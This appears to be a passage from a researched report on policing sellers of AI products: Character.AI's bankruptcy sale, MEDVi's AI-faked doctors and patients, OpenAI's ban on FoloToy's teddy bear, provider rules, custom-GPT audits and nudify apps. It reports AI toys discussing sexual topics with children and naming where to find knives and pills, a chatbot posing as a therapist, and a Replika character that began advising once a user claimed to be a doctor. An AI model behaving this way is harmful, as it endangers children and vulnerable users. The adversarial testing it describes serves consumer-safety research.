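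A seller like Calm Coach's would be even harder to pursue, because the board would first need a name and an address. The good behaviour of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini is only limited reassurance, because Spotlight PA tested them as ordinary consumer products, without a seller's hidden instructions. Replika's character also declined to give advice until the reporter told it that it was a doctor, and a wrapper app can give a rented model that same instruction before the customer starts typing.

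Even Character Technologies, a convenient defendant, became less so when it filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the company cited high costs and potential litigation liabilities. Two days later, 40 attorneys general, including Pennsylvania's, told the bankruptcy court their conditions for any buyer, one of which was the removal of characters that present themselves as therapists, doctors or attorneys. They had tried to negotiate terms with the company before the bankruptcy but failed to reach agreement.

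A draft sale contract left out all nine of the states' conditions (Rijo, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026). By late November, 42 attorneys general opposed the sale, and their main concern had become the private chats from more than 21 million American accounts (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*, 2026). The promise that a conversation would stay "just between you and me" had given users little protection.

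On December 2 the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC was the winning bidder for the platform, with an offer of more than $32 million for the brand, apps, models and other assets. Colin Adams, the company's chief executive, said the platform would keep running and the new owner was committed to its safety standards.

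Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits, but governments can generally continue cases that enforce their regulatory powers, so the filing won't necessarily end Pennsylvania's. The sale is a bigger obstacle because, once it closes, an order against Character Technologies would name a company that no longer runs the chatbots. The board may then have to bring the new owner into the case or start again.

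## MEDVi and the marketing of telehealth drugs

In April 2026 reporters found invented doctors in Facebook advertisements for MEDVi, a Los Angeles company that sells weight-loss drugs online. Anyone could see these advertisements, whereas Character.AI's invented psychiatrist appeared in conversations that mostly only the user could see. MEDVi sells medicine rather than a chatbot, so it isn't a wrapper app. But it used AI to build much of its marketing, it rents its medical service from other companies, and it grew enormously while claims that the FDA considers illegal appeared under its brand. Its case also shows how much enforcement a seller faces when its identity is widely known.

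### Who needs a licence

MEDVi uses a business model called white-label telehealth, in which a marketing company owns the brand and the advertisements, while contractors supply the doctors, prescriptions, pharmacy and shipping. The customer fills in an online questionnaire, which is how nearly all telehealth visits begin (Perrone, 2026, *Telehealth companies keep exposing their customers' medical data. What should they do?*). A telehealth platform passes the answers to a clinician. If the clinician writes a prescription, a pharmacy prepares the drug and ships it.

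| Party | What it does | Licence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Brand | Runs the website and advertises | None specific to health care |
| Affiliate | Sends customers to the brand for a fee | None specific to health care |
| Telehealth platform | Connects the brand with clinicians and pharmacies | Usually none for the software itself |
| Clinician | Decides whether to prescribe | A licence valid in the patient's state |
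| Pharmacy | Prepares and ships the drug | A state pharmacy licence, and usually another from the patient's state |

States license people to prescribe and dispense drugs, and MEDVi does neither. A medical board can take away a doctor's licence, but MEDVi doesn't have one. Many states also forbid companies that doctors don't own from practising medicine, which is one reason the medical group is a separate business. Harrison Dupré, in *AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients*, calls MEDVi "a marketing wrapper for telehealth companies". In this it is much like Calm Coach's seller, who supplies a name and a payment page for someone else's model.

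GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide (sold as Ozempic and Wegovy) and tirzepatide (sold as Mounjaro and Zepbound) treat diabetes and obesity by imitating gut hormones. Pharmacies prepare compounded versions themselves, and the FDA does not check these for safety, effectiveness or quality before sale.

Federal law generally forbids pharmacies to copy an approved drug but makes exceptions, including for shortages. The FDA declared the tirzepatide shortage over in December 2024 and the semaglutide shortage over in February 2025. Many sellers then switched to "personalized" mixtures with added ingredients such as vitamin B12 and argued that these were not copies, as Buntz (2026) recounts in *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi*. In April 2026 the FDA said that such a mixture may still be "essentially a copy" unless the prescriber documents a significant difference for that patient. Supplement makers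 had similarly stayed in business by replacing one prohibited stimulant with another.

### Invented patients and doctors

Matthew Gallagher built MEDVi at home with $20,000, using AI to write code and handle customer service, according to Mediaweek's *AI could make MEDVi $1b in sales*. His tools included ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and the image and video generators Midjourney and Runway. Two companies, CareValidate and OpenLoop Health, handled the doctors, pharmacies, shipping and compliance.

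MEDVi had sales of $401 million in 2025, its first full year, according to Moneywise's *A $1.8 billion AI startup with just 2 employees*. A New York Times profile on April 2, 2026 reported that the company was on track for $1.8 billion that year. Its only full-time employees were Gallagher and a brother, although it also paid contract engineers, account managers and outside agencies. The newspaper had seen the company's financial records, so the revenue figure isn't based only on Gallagher's claims. But the records weren't audited by the newspaper, and some readers doubted that the website had enough traffic to produce such sales.

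The marketing had been dishonest since at least May 2025, when the news site Futurism reported that MEDVi was illustrating its results with AI-generated patients. Someone had used AI to swap the faces in before-and-after photographs that had circulated online for years. The site also displayed the logos of news organisations that had not covered the company, and listed a real doctor who told Futurism he had nothing to do with it. Gallagher later admitted to the Times that the first version of the site had used AI-generated photographs and swapped faces.

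On April 3, 2026, Buntz searched for "medvi" in Meta's public ad library and found more than 5,000 active advertisements. Many ran on pages named after doctors who also appear to be invented. The page for a "Dr. Robert Whitworth", which promoted MEDVi's erectile dysfunction drug, called itself an entertainment website and gave an address that does not seem to exist. Another advertiser was "Professor Albust Dongledore". Several of these characters recited identical scripts.

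MEDVi's website carried a notice that people in its advertisements "may be actors or AI portraying doctors". The notice was at the bottom of the site, but customers saw the doctors in advertisements on Facebook. A customer would have had to click through to the site, scroll to the end and connect the notice with the advertisement.

### What the FDA objected to

The FDA had written to MEDVi about six weeks before the Times published its profile. Its warning letter, dated February 20, 2026, raised two objections about the website medvi.io.

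One was that the site suggested MEDVi had compounded the drugs itself, partly by showing bottles and vials with MEDVi's name on them. The FDA explained its legal reasoning in a letter of the same date to a similar seller, *Viv Health, Inc. dba VIV RX* (2026). A company's name on a drug label, without qualification, represents that company as the sole manufacturer, and the drug is misbranded if that isn't true. A compounded drug is also misbranded if its advertising is false or misleading "in any particular", so the FDA can object to a brand's marketing even though the brand never handles the drug.

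The FDA's other objection was to the claim "Same active ingredient as Wegovy® and Ozempic®" and a matching claim about Mounjaro and Zepbound. It said these falsely implied that it had approved or evaluated the compounded products. The claims may be literally true, but the FDA's concern is that customers will take them to mean that the compounded products are as well tested as the brand-name drugs, which they are not.

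The FDA's letter to MEDVi dealt with labels and ingredients. In the passages that Buntz quotes, the agency did not object to the invented doctors or patients. It had examined a website, not Facebook, and it warned MEDVi that the letter's list of violations was incomplete. Even so, journalists rather than the FDA found the fake physicians.

The FDA's letter did not itself impose a fine, and it gave VIV RX the usual 15 working days to reply. MEDVi would have taken in about $23 million during those three weeks at its average rate of sales in 2025.

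### Blaming an affiliate

An affiliate is an outside marketer who earns a fee for each customer they send to a company. In a statement on April 8, Gallagher said that medvi.io belonged to an affiliate marketing agency with "outdated copy" on its site, and that MEDVi's real address was medvi.org. Gallagher also said that MEDVi had told the agency to remove the material and "has never received a letter from the FDA".

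That last claim is hard to believe. The FDA addressed its letter to "MEDVi, LLC dba MEDVi" at 131 Continental Drive in Newark, Delaware. In July 2026, Webull carried a promotional article about MEDVi's erectile dysfunction drug that gives the same address. When Futurism first reported on medvi.io, the site did not mention an affiliate and listed a medvi.org email address for customers to write to. Harrison Dupré asked MEDVi who the affiliate was and when it had taken over the site, but got no answer.

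The company's own site, medvi.org, had the same problem. Archived copies show that it displayed MEDVi-branded bottles in December 2025, when the FDA was reviewing medvi.io, and that the pictures disappeared from the homepage after the February letter. This is the best evidence that the letter had some effect. But in April a welcome page on the site still showed a MEDVi-branded bottle of tirzepatide tablets, along with AI-generated doctors in MEDVi lab coats.

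The affiliate defence may be partly true of the Facebook advertisements. Gallagher told Business Insider that "maybe 30%" of MEDVi's advertising went through affiliates, and that its policy required affiliates to disclose AI doctors or not use them. Affiliates who earn a fee per customer have an incentive to exaggerate, and a company with thousands of advertisements may not see them all. But if Gallagher's estimate is right, most of the advertising did not go through affiliates.

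Using affiliates does not necessarily protect a company in court either. In 2016 a federal appeals court held LeadClick, which managed an affiliate network, liable for fake news sites that its affiliates used to sell weight-loss products. LeadClick knew about the deception and had the authority to control it. The court also rejected LeadClick's defence under Section 230, the immunity for online platforms that Character Technologies may rely on in Pennsylvania.

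An affiliate scheme also leaves a record of who referred each customer, because the company has to know which affiliate to pay. In *James v. Medvi LLC*, a private suit filed in California in March 2026, the plaintiff complains of an email headed "This might be the easiest way to start Ozempic". It came from a nonsensical address, but its link led to a MEDVi page with tracking codes. An agency with the power to demand records could use such codes to identify the sender.

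Calm Coach's seller could use affiliates in a similar way. The store listing would promise relaxation, while an affiliate's advertisement would promise a cure for depression. The FDA can consider claims by a seller's representatives when deciding a product's intended use, but it would first have to see the advertisement and connect it to the seller.

### After the press took notice

In April, the number of active MEDVi advertisements fell from more than 5,000 to about 2,800 after Business Insider questioned Gallagher. On April 6, Buntz found that many of the apparently invented doctors were gone. On April 10, MEDVi also removed two real physicians from its website after Buntz asked them for comment.

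Publicity probably caused much of the fall in advertisements, which came within a week of the press reports, but most small sellers will never face such publicity. The FDA had not brought about a similar fall in six weeks, though it had not asked MEDVi to remove the doctors. The count covers advertisements that mention MEDVi, not the number of people who saw them, and nobody reported how many of the remaining 2,800 featured an invented doctor. Affiliates could also have returned later under new names.

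MEDVi stayed in business. The July article on Webull announced a new formula for the erectile dysfunction drug and described the same arrangement of separate companies as before. The FDA does not appear to have sought an injunction or seizure against the company, or to have published a letter closing the case.

Accounts differ on whether the FTC sued MEDVi or was only asked to investigate it. By early December 2026 the FTC does not appear to have announced any case against the company, and private plaintiffs filed all the lawsuits that Buntz lists. One concerned unwanted phone calls or texts. MEDVi failed to appear in court, and the plaintiff dropped the case after the court noted the default. The *James* suit could cost MEDVi much more. The plaintiff seeks $1,000 for each unlawful email on behalf of at least 100,000 people, so the damages could exceed $100 million if each of them received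 one.

The FTC could probably bring a case. Since October 2024, an FTC rule has banned testimonials from customers who do not exist, including AI-generated ones, and a company that knowingly breaks the rule can face penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. MEDVi's altered patient photographs seem to fall clearly under the rule. The rule mainly concerns customers and celebrities, so it applies less clearly to invented doctors, but the general ban on deceptive advertising covers them.

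The FTC has already acted against a smaller company in this market. In July 2025 it accused NextMed, which sold GLP-1 weight-loss programmes, of using fake testimonials, hiding costs and making unsupported claims about weight loss. The FTC later approved a final order binding the company and its principals, Robert Epstein and Frank Leonardo. The settlement required a payment of only $150,000, but naming the principals was more useful because they cannot escape the order by starting another company.

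### More than 95 letters

MEDVi's letter was part of a larger campaign. On September 16, 2025, the FDA's drug centre posted a batch of letters about drug advertising (Fortune, 2025). One went to Hims & Hers, the best-known company in the business. According to the health news site MedShadow, the FDA objected to the company's claim "Same active ingredient as Ozempic and Wegovy".

The FDA had therefore publicly objected to almost exactly this phrase, in a letter to the market leader, about three months before it found the phrase on medvi.io. Anyone in the trade who read the September letters would have known that the agency considered the claim illegal, so whoever ran medvi.io either had not read them or was not deterred by them.

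On March 3, 2026, the FDA announced 30 more letters, including MEDVi's. Moon, Alkire and Close, who write for a diabetes research firm, name 29 of the recipients, which range from large telehealth brands to local clinics. The FDA's letter to one of them, *Join Josie* (2026), has an email address for the company but no street address. Another 25 letters followed in June. In *FDA takes aim at misleading online claims for compounded GLP-1 drugs* (2026), McDermott Will & Schulte count more than 40 letters for late 2025, which brings the total to more than 95 in about nine months.

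Sellers' wording had begun to vary by June. Some described their products as containing clinically studied ingredients or coming from an "FDA-approved pharmacy", according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026). The FDA does not approve pharmacies. Sellers may have been replacing the phrases in earlier letters with new ones, as supplement companies do, or the FDA may have found old claims that it had previously missed.

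Nobody appears to have published a count of how many recipients changed their claims. The letters give the web addresses and quote the offending words, and the Internet Archive keeps dated copies of many sites, so a researcher could check all 30 of the March recipients in a day or two. Without that count, the number of letters shows little beyond the FDA's effort.

### The suit against Hims & Hers

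Hims & Hers has since faced stronger enforcement, though for different conduct. In July 2026 the FTC, California and Utah sued the company in federal court. They allege that it promised privacy while sharing customers' health information with Meta and other advertising platforms, according to Law360's *FTC Says Hims & Hers Shares Health Data, Misleads Users*. They also allege that it enrolled customers automatically in recurring prescriptions and bypassed live consultations with doctors. The company called the claims "baseless", according to Hughes (2026), *FTC sues Hims & Hers over alleged privacy violations, deceptive billing practices*. The FTC (2026) announced that five more states joined the suit in November. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

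The FTC has brought similar cases against more than half a dozen telehealth companies, including the therapy service BetterHelp. It tends to focus on privacy and billing, where the evidence is usually clearer than for health claims. An investigator can record what data a website sends to Meta, or how many clicks it takes to cancel. Perrone notes that federal health-privacy law generally doesn't cover these companies, which leaves the FTC as the main federal agency able to act.

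Such a case may still deter sellers from making false health claims if it makes the whole business less profitable. But a company could settle it by changing its data settings and cancellation page, and continue advertising compounded drugs as before.

### The prosecutions over Adderall

Done and Cerebral, two telehealth companies that grew quickly during the pandemic, faced much harsher consequences. Both arranged online prescriptions for Adderall, a stimulant for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) that people also misuse.

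In November 2025 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Done's founder, Ruthia He, and its clinical president, David Brody, of conspiring to distribute controlled substances and to commit health care fraud. The jury also convicted Ruthia He of conspiring to obstruct justice. According to prosecutors, Done spent tens of millions of dollars on deceptive social-media advertising, kept first appointments short, discouraged follow-up care and let customers refill prescriptions automatically. It arranged prescriptions for more than 40 million pills and took in over $100 million, about a quarter of the sales MEDVi reported for 2025 alone. The drug charges carried up to 20 years in prison.

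Cerebral avoided a trial in November 2024, when it agreed to pay about $3.65 million and federal prosecutors in Brooklyn agreed not to charge it over practices that had encouraged clinicians to prescribe stimulants. Seven months earlier, it had agreed to pay more than $7 million to settle an FTC case about privacy and cancellations. Investors had valued the company at $4.8 billion in 2021, so neither payment would have looked large to a seller considering the same risk.

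Both cases were slow. Done's scheme began in early 2020, the arrests came in June 2024, and the verdict came 17 months later. Pharmacies, which didn't have to prove a crime, moved much faster. In May 2022, more than two years before prosecutors resolved either case, CVS and Walmart said they would stop filling prescriptions for controlled drugs from Done and Cerebral.

Enforcement also put patients at risk. When the government arrested Done's executives, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention warned that 30,000 to 50,000 people might lose access to treatment, and that some might turn to counterfeit pills. Many of these people presumably did have ADHD.

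### Why prosecutors could reach them

The most important difference between Done and MEDVi is the drugs they sold. Adderall is a controlled substance, and distributing it without a legitimate medical purpose is a serious crime for anyone, including a founder with no medical licence. Semaglutide and tirzepatide are not controlled. Selling a misbranded drug is also a crime, but a first offence without fraudulent intent is only a misdemeanour. This is why Done's founder faced decades in prison, while MEDVi, which has the same business structure, has so far only received a letter.

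Done and Cerebral also left more evidence. They employed managers and worked with many clinicians, some of whom objected to what they saw. A former Cerebral executive accused the company of overprescribing in a 2022 lawsuit. MEDVi's only full-time employees are two brothers. A company that uses AI in place of staff has fewer people who might report it, so investigators would have to rely more on records from MEDVi's contractors.

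MEDVi was still easy to find. It has a famous founder, a Delaware address and hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, so anonymity cannot explain why it has faced no public penalty. If we apply the calculation Calm Coach's seller made earlier, MEDVi was almost certain to be caught, but the penalty was zero and the lost revenue was probably small. An agency would have to raise the penalty or the lost revenue to change the result.

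Gallagher's defence is that white-label telemedicine has helped to lower drug prices, and that doctors, not marketers, decide who gets a prescription. This has some merit, because a fake doctor in an advertisement does less harm if a careful clinician examines each customer, and many people cannot afford the branded drugs. But a clinician's approval does not help a customer whose drug doesn't work. Jon Slotkin, a neurosurgeon and hospital executive, told Futurism, in effect, that there was no human data on weight loss from tirzepatide tablets.

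A class action filed in Delaware in November 2025 against OpenLoop and Triad Rx, a compounding pharmacy, concerns those tablets. The plaintiff bought them through MEDVi but did not sue it. According to the complaint, at least a dozen nearly identical brands sold the same product through OpenLoop's systems. If that is right, closing MEDVi would send many of its customers to another brand with the same tablets, while an order against the pharmacy would stop the supply to every brand.

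Regulators have more power over these suppliers, because pharmacies and clinicians can lose their licences. Suppliers can also drop a brand without waiting for a regulator, as CVS and Walmart did. They may not know what each brand promises in its advertisements, but they could make honest advertising a condition of supply and search Meta's ad library, as Buntz did. They have little reason to do so while each new brand brings them more prescriptions to fill.

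## OpenAI's ban on the maker of an AI teddy bear

CVS and Walmart cut off Done and Cerebral two years before prosecutors resolved either case, and a model provider can drop a seller even faster. In November 2025 OpenAI suspended FoloToy, a Singapore company that sells talking stuffed animals, about a day after a consumer group published a test of its teddy bear. FoloToy was selling the bear again within two weeks. The news site Futurism then reported, probably incorrectly, that OpenAI had restored the company's access.

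### What happened, in order

The bear, called Kumma, cost $99. Like most AI toys, it sends a child's words over the internet to an AI model and speaks the reply, so it is much like a wrapper app inside a soft toy. Customers could choose the model on FoloToy's web portal.

The US PIRG Education Fund, which had also tested Character.AI's "therapist", tested Kumma and three other toys for its annual safety report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). Kumma did worst, and when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, it discussed sexual topics in detail and brought up new ones. Futurism reported that when Kumma ran on a model from the French company Mistral, it told the testers where to find knives, pills and matches. According to CP24's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025), the researchers accepted that a child would be unlikely to ask their follow-up questions, but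 they were surprised that the toy continued the conversation.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 13, 2025 | PIRG publishes its test |
| November 14 | PIRG announces that OpenAI has suspended FoloToy, and FoloToy halts sales of all its products |
| November 24 or 25 | FoloToy announces that it is gradually resuming sales |
| Late November | FoloToy's website names Coze, a ByteDance product, as Kumma's chatbot, while its portal lists OpenAI's GPT-5.1 |
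| December | PIRG tests Kumma again and finds it better behaved |
| March 2026 | OpenAI tells PIRG that FoloToy's access is still revoked |

Reports differ on some of these dates. On a Sunday, OpenAI gave Fox Business a statement about the suspension, and OPB's *Consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025) dated the suspension to the following week. PIRG had already published OpenAI's confirmation on Friday, November 14, so the later reports probably reflect when OpenAI repeated it to journalists. Reports of FoloToy's return differ by one day, which may be due to the time difference between America and Singapore.

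It is unclear whether OpenAI restored FoloToy's access. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, inferred that it had because customers could select two versions of GPT-5.1 in the portal. Neither company answered Landymore's request for confirmation. At about the same time, the South China Morning Post reported that Kumma now used Coze, according to FoloToy's website. The two reports could both be true, since the portal offered several models. Coze is a platform for building apps on AI models (KrASIA, *ByteDance launches Coze, its new AI agent platform, in beta*), so parents can't tell from the name which model Kumma uses.

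The best evidence came four months later, when OpenAI told PIRG that the ban was still in force. FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1. Landymore, in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, suggests that FoloToy may have been making a false claim or may have opened a new account under another name. It could also have been using one of OpenAI's open-weight models, but GPT-5.1 isn't one of them, so the advertising would still have been false. OpenAI would not clarify. OpenAI probably suspended FoloToy by November 14 and never lifted the suspension, though FoloToy may have found a way around it.

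### Whether the ban made the bear safer

In December, PIRG found that Kumma no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual fetishes, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. This improvement took a month and was a better result than most of the FDA's letters to supplement companies achieved.

The improvement can't all be credited to OpenAI's ban, however. FoloToy says it strengthened its content filters during a week-long audit. It may also have changed the model, and it knew which subjects PIRG would test again. The dangerous household advice had come from a Mistral model, which OpenAI could not withdraw, and Mistral does not appear to have announced any action.

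FoloToy presents the halt in sales as voluntary. "This was not a regulatory requirement. It was a choice," it wrote in *Building AI Toys for Families*. This seems partly right, because the company could presumably have kept selling Kumma with another company's model. Futurism reported that FoloToy first planned to withdraw only Kumma but then stopped selling everything. FoloToy said in its LinkedIn statement, quoted in MustShareNews' *S'pore firm's AI teddy back on shelves after suspension*, that it was the only one of the three start-ups criticised by PIRG to suspend sales.

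### How a provider polices its customers

A provider's control over an app starts with the usage policy that the seller accepts when opening an account. The provider may also check who the seller is and what it plans to build. After that, the provider relies mainly on software that scans requests, and then on warnings and suspensions, like those in OpenAI's procedure for GPT-5. A suspended customer can appeal to OpenAI, but neither OpenAI nor FoloToy appears to have said whether FoloToy appealed. OpenAI did not disclose the terms of the suspension.

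OpenAI had a large advantage over the regulators in earlier cases because a provider normally receives an app's hidden instructions along with its users' messages. FoloToy presumably instructed the model to talk like a friendly bear to a child. OpenAI could search developers' instructions for words like "toy" or "toddler" and look more closely at the accounts it found. It says it runs classifiers to help ensure that its services are not used to harm minors, but it has not said whether they flagged Kumma before PIRG did.

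A provider can't see the toy's box, its advertising or the age of the person talking to it, and may not know which product an account belongs to. When reporters asked about Alilo, a toymaker whose AI bunny PIRG also criticised, OpenAI said it had seen no activity from Alilo's internet domain. Alilo may not have used OpenAI's models, or it may have registered with a different address or bought access through another company.

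### Rules on medical advice and children's products

The health rules Calm Coach had to follow would depend on which provider's model it rented. OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, forbid tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Anthropic's 2025 policy requires a qualified professional to review medical and mental-health guidance before it reaches a consumer, and the app must disclose that it uses AI. But the policy exempts wellness advice on subjects such as sleep and stress. Google's terms for Gemini developers forbid using the models in clinical practice or to give medical advice.

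Calm Coach's listing would therefore fit Anthropic's exemption, much as it fits the FDA's wellness policy, but advice to a customer about stopping medication would not.

AI providers often set looser rules for developers of children's products than for their own chatbots. The table draws on Landymore and on NBC News Clone's *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, a rewritten copy of an NBC News story from March 2026.

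| Provider | Minimum age for its own chatbot | Developers' products for children | Asked PIRG about minors at sign-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13 | Allowed, but the developer must keep minors safe | No |
| Google | 13 | Forbidden if aimed at, or likely to attract, under-18s | No |
| Anthropic | 18 | Allowed with extra safeguards | Yes |
| xAI | 13 | No matching age limit in its business terms | No |

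The last column comes from a test that PIRG published in March 2026. Its researchers applied for developer access at these four companies and Meta. Four of the five required little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the researchers planned to build and whether it was for minors. The researchers then used three of the platforms to build chatbots that imitated an AI teddy bear, each in less than 15 minutes.

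According to the NBC copy, those three were Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. So neither Anthropic's question nor Google's outright ban on products for children stopped the researchers. NBC also found that Anthropic never showed its extra rules on products for minors to developers who signed up as individuals, as someone like Calm Coach's seller probably would.

The test shows how easy it is to open an account and build a prototype, but not how long a finished toy with thousands of users would survive, since monitoring might catch it later. PIRG's search of online shops is some evidence that such products do survive. PIRG found more than 20 toys whose sellers claimed to use OpenAI's models and five whose sellers claimed to use Google's, apparently in breach of Google's terms. The true numbers could be lower, because some sellers misspelled the models' names or claimed to use both companies' models,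 or higher, because sellers who break the rules have good reason not to name the model.

### Audits of custom GPTs

Providers might enforce their restrictions better where they control more of the product. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up with their own instructions and can offer to others through OpenAI's GPT Store. OpenAI hosts the model, the instructions and the store listing, so the builder can hide very little from it.

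*Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) tested 782 custom GPTs for compliance with OpenAI's policies. Software wrote prompts designed to get each GPT to break a particular rule, and a language model judged the replies. The model agreed closely with human reviewers. It found signs of violations in 58.7 percent of the GPTs, and popular ones were no more compliant than obscure ones.

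The researchers sampled only romantic, cybersecurity and academic GPTs, so this figure does not describe the whole store. OpenAI's store rules forbade GPTs devoted to romantic companionship, so many in the romantic category broke the rules regardless of how they behaved. The researchers also traced most of the violations to behaviour that came from the underlying model rather than from the builders.

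In *GPTracker*, Shen and colleagues (2025) instead searched about 755,000 custom GPTs for ones built for forbidden purposes, and identified about 2,000, or 0.3 percent. The two results are compatible because few builders set out to break the rules, but many ordinary GPTs will break them if a user presses them to. OpenAI can find a GPT built for fraud by reading its instructions, but this won't help much when the instructions are innocent and the model produces forbidden output anyway.

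AI toys have a similar problem. Common Sense Media (2026), a group that reviews media for families, tested three of them in January and judged 27 percent of their outputs inappropriate for children. In November PIRG tested seven chatbot toys, and two, GoLabs' AI Panda and Alilo's Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and said where to find dangerous objects. Their filters became less reliable as conversations went on, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), so a provider that tested each toy for five minutes might have approved both.

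The providers' figures don't show how often they act against such sellers. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of accounts since February 2024, but those cases mostly involved hackers, scammers and propagandists. A more useful report would list how many consumer apps a provider had cut off, why, and whether its own monitoring or an outsider had found each problem.

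### Are providers the fastest enforcers?

On speed alone, OpenAI's enforcement compares well with the government's. The FDA took eleven months to close its case against WHOOP, and Pennsylvania had no ruling against Character Technologies seven months after it sued. OpenAI did not have to prove that anyone was hurt, hold a hearing or find out where FoloToy's executives lived, and it could act against a company in Singapore as easily as one in California.

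OpenAI acted quickly, but only after PIRG had investigated the toy and published its findings. A seller whose products nobody tests may never face a ban. PIRG is a small group, and the four toys it examined in 2025 and seven in 2026 are a tiny share of the apps and toys built on rented models.

Providers also have mixed incentives to enforce their rules. OpenAI loses very little money by banning FoloToy, but it has a partnership with Mattel, one of the world's largest toymakers. A quick ban on a small customer during a week of bad publicity is weak evidence that OpenAI would treat a large customer the same way.

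Retailers have followed a similar pattern. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed toys after PIRG flagged them in its 2026 report, according to *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026). On November 23 more than 150 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling children's chatbot toys. By December 2 Amazon had removed most of them but eBay had not, according to *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of "Chucky"-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026).

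*Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that Amazon now requires brands to get approval before selling AI toys. This requirement probably covers more toys than a model provider's ban, because it applies whichever model the toy uses. KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* adds that a California law will soon ban sales of such toys for four years.

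### Switching suppliers

FoloToy says its toys do not rely on any single model provider by default. This is sensible, since any provider can have an outage or raise its prices, but it also makes a ban much less effective. Many providers accept requests in the same format as OpenAI's, so a developer can often switch by changing a web address, an API key and the name of the model.

Suppose Calm Coach takes in $300,000 a year and needs three days to connect a new model. The ban would cost the seller about $2,500, and probably less, because subscribers pay by the month and few will cancel over a short outage. Providers would have to ban Calm Coach about 25 times a year to offset the $60,000 that the forbidden use brings in.

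A ban would hurt a seller more if providers told each other about it. A seller who lost access to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the same day would have to use a less familiar supplier or an open-weight model. But a shared blacklist would also make mistakes more harmful, because a developer whom one company banned by accident could lose access to all of them. The list would therefore need a quick appeals process and a clear reason for each entry. It would also work only if the providers knew who their customers were.

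### Stricter identity checks

The main objection to stricter checks is that they burden small developers. A company like Mattel has lawyers to fill in forms, but a student building a homework app usually doesn't. Some honest developers also live in countries whose identity documents a provider doesn't accept. Since April 2025 OpenAI has required some developers to verify their organisation with a government-issued document before using its most advanced models. One document can verify only one organisation every 90 days, which makes it harder for a banned developer to return under a new name. However, developers can build a soothing chatbot or a talking bear without the most advanced models.

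Providers could ask everyone what they are building, as Anthropic asked PIRG, and demand identification and a test version only from makers of riskier products, namely those that are for children or give health advice. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote PIRG's report, told Landymore that an AI company should at least want a list of everyone who says they are making a product for kids. A dishonest seller would lie, but the provider would then have a simple reason to close the account. The lie would also be good evidence of what the seller had tried to hide, if a regulator obtained it.

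The provider's records could matter most when nobody else can identify a toy's maker. In November 2026 the BBC tested a £75 plush toy, sold online in Britain as My Baby Bunny, which responded to a question about the word "sexual" as if the reporter had threatened to hurt herself. *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that the BBC asked the website that sold the toy, people in the industry and several possible manufacturers, but could not find out who made it. If the toy runs on a rented model, somebody is paying for it, so the provider has at least a payment record to start from.

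## Nudify apps in the Apple and Google stores

Amazon started requiring approval for AI toys only after a consumer group had tested them. Apple and Google already reviewed apps before letting people download them, and both ban nudify apps, but researchers who searched their stores in 2026 found dozens. Apple and Google have more control over sellers than any regulator in the earlier cases. They host the software, know which account submitted it, collect many of the payments and can remove an app without going to court.

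### How the stores police apps

To sell an iPhone app, a developer opens an account with Apple and submits the app for review against Apple's guidelines. Google runs a similar process for its Play Store. But many apps load some of their content from the developer's website, and the developer can change that content after approval without resubmitting the app.

Google's rules forbid apps that "claim to undress people or see through clothing", even as a prank. They also require apps that offer generative AI to block forbidden content. Until October 2026 Apple relied on a broader ban on "overtly sexual or pornographic material".

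Each app also has an age rating, which parents can use to limit what a child downloads. The rating depends on the developer's own description of the app. Google says an outside body, the International Age Rating Coalition, sets the ratings in its store, but a developer who leaves out the sexual features will still get a rating for children.

When a store finds a violation, it can warn the developer, remove the app or terminate the developer's account. Removal stops new downloads. Termination is much harsher because the developer loses every app on the account. Apple often terminates accounts under section 3.2(f) of its developer agreement, which covers dishonest or fraudulent conduct.

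### Three audits in one year

The Tech Transparency Project, an advocacy group that investigates large technology companies, audited both stores three times in 2026. Its researchers tested each app by uploading an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman who does not exist and asking the app to undress her or put her face on a nude body.

| Audit | How the researchers searched | Nudify apps found | Removals afterwards |
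|---|---|---|---|
| January 27 | Obvious search terms, plus a list from CNBC | 55 on Google, 47 on Apple | Google 31, Apple 28 |
| April 15 | First ten results for each of seven terms | 20 of 49 on Google, 18 of 46 on Apple | Google 7, Apple 15 |
| October 19 | First 15 results for each of 14 terms, on accounts for a 13-year-old | 135 across both stores | Neither company's statement gave a number |

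In January, the Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* identified 64 different apps, 38 of which were in both stores. Some produced full nudity and others only a bikini or underwear. The researchers used only free features, and counted some apps because their home screens advertised templates for making such images. Apple told CNBC that it had removed 28 apps and warned other developers, though the group counted 27 removals.

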